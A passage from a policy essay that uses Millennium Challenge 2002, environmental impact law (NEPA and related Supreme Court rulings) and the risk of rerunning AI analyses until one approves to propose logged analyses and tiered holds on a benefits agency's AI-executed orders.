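*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, reports that the controllers did count four lesser ships as destroyed, but had worked backwards from the number of ships the blue team needed to carry on. Later, when the blue team could not gather enough force to attack four islands, the controllers had the red team script a surrender on two of them. From the start, the analysis plan had defined success as "validation, refinement,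 modification, and/or revision" of the new way of fighting, which left out the possibility of rejecting it.

Officials told the press that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and, according to Zenko, never heard back. In its own 752-page report, which stayed out of public view for years, the command conceded that the controllers had constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted".

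The decision to refloat the ships has a reasonable defence. Naval Gazing (2018), a hobbyist's website, argues that faults in the simulation caused the defeat. The real exercise had to stay inside a small area to avoid civilian traffic, which put the simulated fleet unrealistically close to the shore, and the controllers had switched off the model of the ships' defences because it kept targeting airliners. The site acknowledges that the official report does not give this as the cause. Even if the defeat was realistic, ending a three-week exercise after ten minutes would have wasted the chance to test everything else. Van Riper was also a known sceptic of the new concepts and had set out to beat them.

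Restarting the game was probably sensible, but using the restricted version as proof that the concepts worked was not. B. B. Bell, the general whose fleet Van Riper sank, called the defeat a "eureka" moment and later set up at least 20 red teams of his own. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, asked Kernan what the exercise had taught them about Iraq, according to The Spokesman-Review. But Zenko concludes that Rumsfeld and other senior officials were unable or unwilling to hear the bad news.

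### Running it again until it says yes

An AI analysis takes twenty minutes, so a decision-maker who dislikes the result can quickly get a new report by describing the order more favourably or trying another model. A second attempt at a $250 million exercise is much harder to hide.

Suppose half of all orders are sound, and that each analysis approves 80 per cent of sound orders and 20 per cent of unsound ones. The head stops at the first approval and shows colleagues only that report. If the results are independent, repeated attempts make the approval much less informative:

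| Attempts the head will make | Chance that an unsound order gets an approval | Chance that an approved order is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |

The colleagues learn almost nothing from an approval after ten attempts, since they already knew that half of all orders are sound. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. But rewording the question can change a model's answer, and a determined head would keep rewording it.

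The head could not go back to April and rerun the eleven weeks in the hope of fewer complaints from claimants. Banning reruns of the analysis would be a mistake, because a rerun is justified when the facts have changed or somebody has found an error. The agency could instead log every run in a record the head cannot edit, and require the report to include them all.

### People waste delays too

Delay does not ensure that people reconsider, and it can make them more stubborn. In the online bargaining experiment, most people who had rejected an unfair offer rejected it again the next day. In 1968 Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a racecourse how confident they were in their horse. Those who had just placed a $2 bet were more confident than those who were about to, though they had learned nothing new about the horse. The head's eleven weeks also come after the commitment, and the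 head could spend them collecting stories about fraudsters and preparing a defence for the minister. The officials behind Robodebt had years to do the same.

This reply is strong where delay helped because the head paid attention during it. A clear report at one o'clock may do more good than eleven weeks of complaints that reach the head as a monthly total. The reply is weaker where delay gives other people time to act. Claimants can find a lawyer, the newspaper can correct its figures, and a caseworker can notice the extra pay packet, even if the head spends the whole period writing speeches.

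### Making foresight compulsory

A legislature can require analysis, so it no longer depends on the decision-maker's curiosity. The United States did this for environmental harm with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement. The statement must cover the expected effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the action would commit irreversibly. Under the regulations, the agency also had to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to serious opposing views.

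The law therefore requires the agency to ask about the consequences and governs much of how the question is framed, but it does not require the agency to act on what it learns. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a planned ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service had compared five levels of development, from none to 16 lifts, and opponents argued that it also needed a complete plan for limiting the harm before it could issue a permit. The Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the Act forbids "uninformed" but not "unwise" action, so once the Service had properly identified and evaluated the harm, it could decide that skiing was worth the loss of every mule deer in the herd.

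The Court still thought these procedures were almost certain to affect what agencies decide, partly because publication lets outsiders comment and prepare. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) credit impact assessment with forcing close examination of a project's effects, but also describe the criticism that it ignores politics and assumes people make decisions in an unrealistic way. Under a law like this, the head of the benefits agency would have to publish a report on the order and answer the comments, but could then still stop all 40,000 payments.

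A more recent ruling gives agencies more freedom in how they frame their analysis. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains the case, which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had accepted that the line would increase oil production, but had not studied in detail the effects of drilling and refining the oil. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the board did not have to, since it had no authority over either activity. The majority also told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" about what an environmental impact statement covers and in how much detail.

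The Columbia paper doubts that this changes much, because agencies already won most of these cases and courts can still ask whether the final decision was reasonable and reasonably explained. The railway board's grounds would not let a benefits agency ignore evictions, since the agency could prevent them by continuing to pay. But a deferential court might accept a single vague paragraph about them.

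Vagueness is already a problem in these documents. In the 1980s researchers compared 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements with what had happened. Few were clearly wrong, but only 30 per cent were clearly close to the outcome, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The auditors could check only 488 of them and judged 383 accurate or nearly so, which is 78 per cent of those they could check and 44 per cent of the total. AI forecasts could improve on this if the law required a probability and a date for each one, because an auditor could then score them.

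Compulsory analysis also brought back delay. *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2025) reports that the median statement finished in 2024 had taken 2.2 years. Some of the Act's effect may therefore come from the time the statements take rather than from what they contain. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley, 2026) concludes that most of the cost of American permitting comes from agencies and developers protecting themselves against defeat in court. Lawsuits are rare, with about one for every 450 decisions between 2001 and 2013 according to research that Columbia Law School cites, but an agency can't know in advance which decision someone will challenge. AI could write such documents much faster, but it could also make them much longer.

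Politicians may remove a check if it is slow and expensive enough. In December 2026 the White House announced in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) that Congress had passed a permitting reform bill. Bookbinder (2026) argues in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* that the bill would exempt more projects from review, set strict deadlines and make what remained of the Act unenforceable. Bookbinder opposes the bill and analysed an October draft, so the version that passed may be milder.

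### A hold that depends on the analysis

An agency head can still ignore a compulsory report, and a compulsory delay for every order wastes time on harmless ones. The agency could combine the two by using the analysis to set how long its agents must wait before carrying out an order.

American environmental law already adjusts the amount of analysis in this way. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) covers three kinds of document: exclusions for categories of action that normally do little harm, shorter assessments, and full impact statements. Most federal energy projects get a streamlined review or need no federal approval at all, according to a 2024 study by David Adelman. The benefits agency could set its holds on the same principle:

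| What the analysis finds | How long the agents wait |
|---|---|
| The order affects few people, and the agency could undo any harm | No hold |
| It affects many people, but the agency could undo the harm within days | Three days |
| It could do serious harm that the agency could not undo | Three weeks, or until the deciding evidence arrives |
| There is no analysis | Eleven weeks |

The last row gives even an impatient head a reason to ask for the analysis. If 900 of the head's 1,000 orders a year needed no hold, 80 needed three days and 20 needed three weeks, the average hold would be about two-thirds of a day. The order to stop 40,000 payments would fall in the third row, because some families could lose their homes. The agency could set the exact length of a hold by comparing the harm from waiting with what it expects to learn, as in the section on evidence.

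The rule would also give the head a reason to manipulate the analysis, since a favourable result would save three weeks. Someone else should therefore write the questions, and the first result should stand unless the facts change. In an emergency, the head could override the hold by giving written reasons, but only for the first few hundred payments.

The analysis will sometimes clear an order that should have been held. To find out how often, the agency could choose 5 per cent of the cleared orders at random, or 45 a year, hold them for three days anyway and have caseworkers check them. If the caseworkers found serious flaws in nine of them, roughly a fifth of the other cleared orders would have serious flaws too, and the agency would need stricter criteria.

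Somebody also has to use the hold for useful work, such as ringing claimants or writing to employers, or the head may just wait for it to end. Nobody could waive the old delay, but the new one would be a setting in the agents' software, so the power to shorten it should belong to someone who does not report to the head, such as a tribunal or an outside board.
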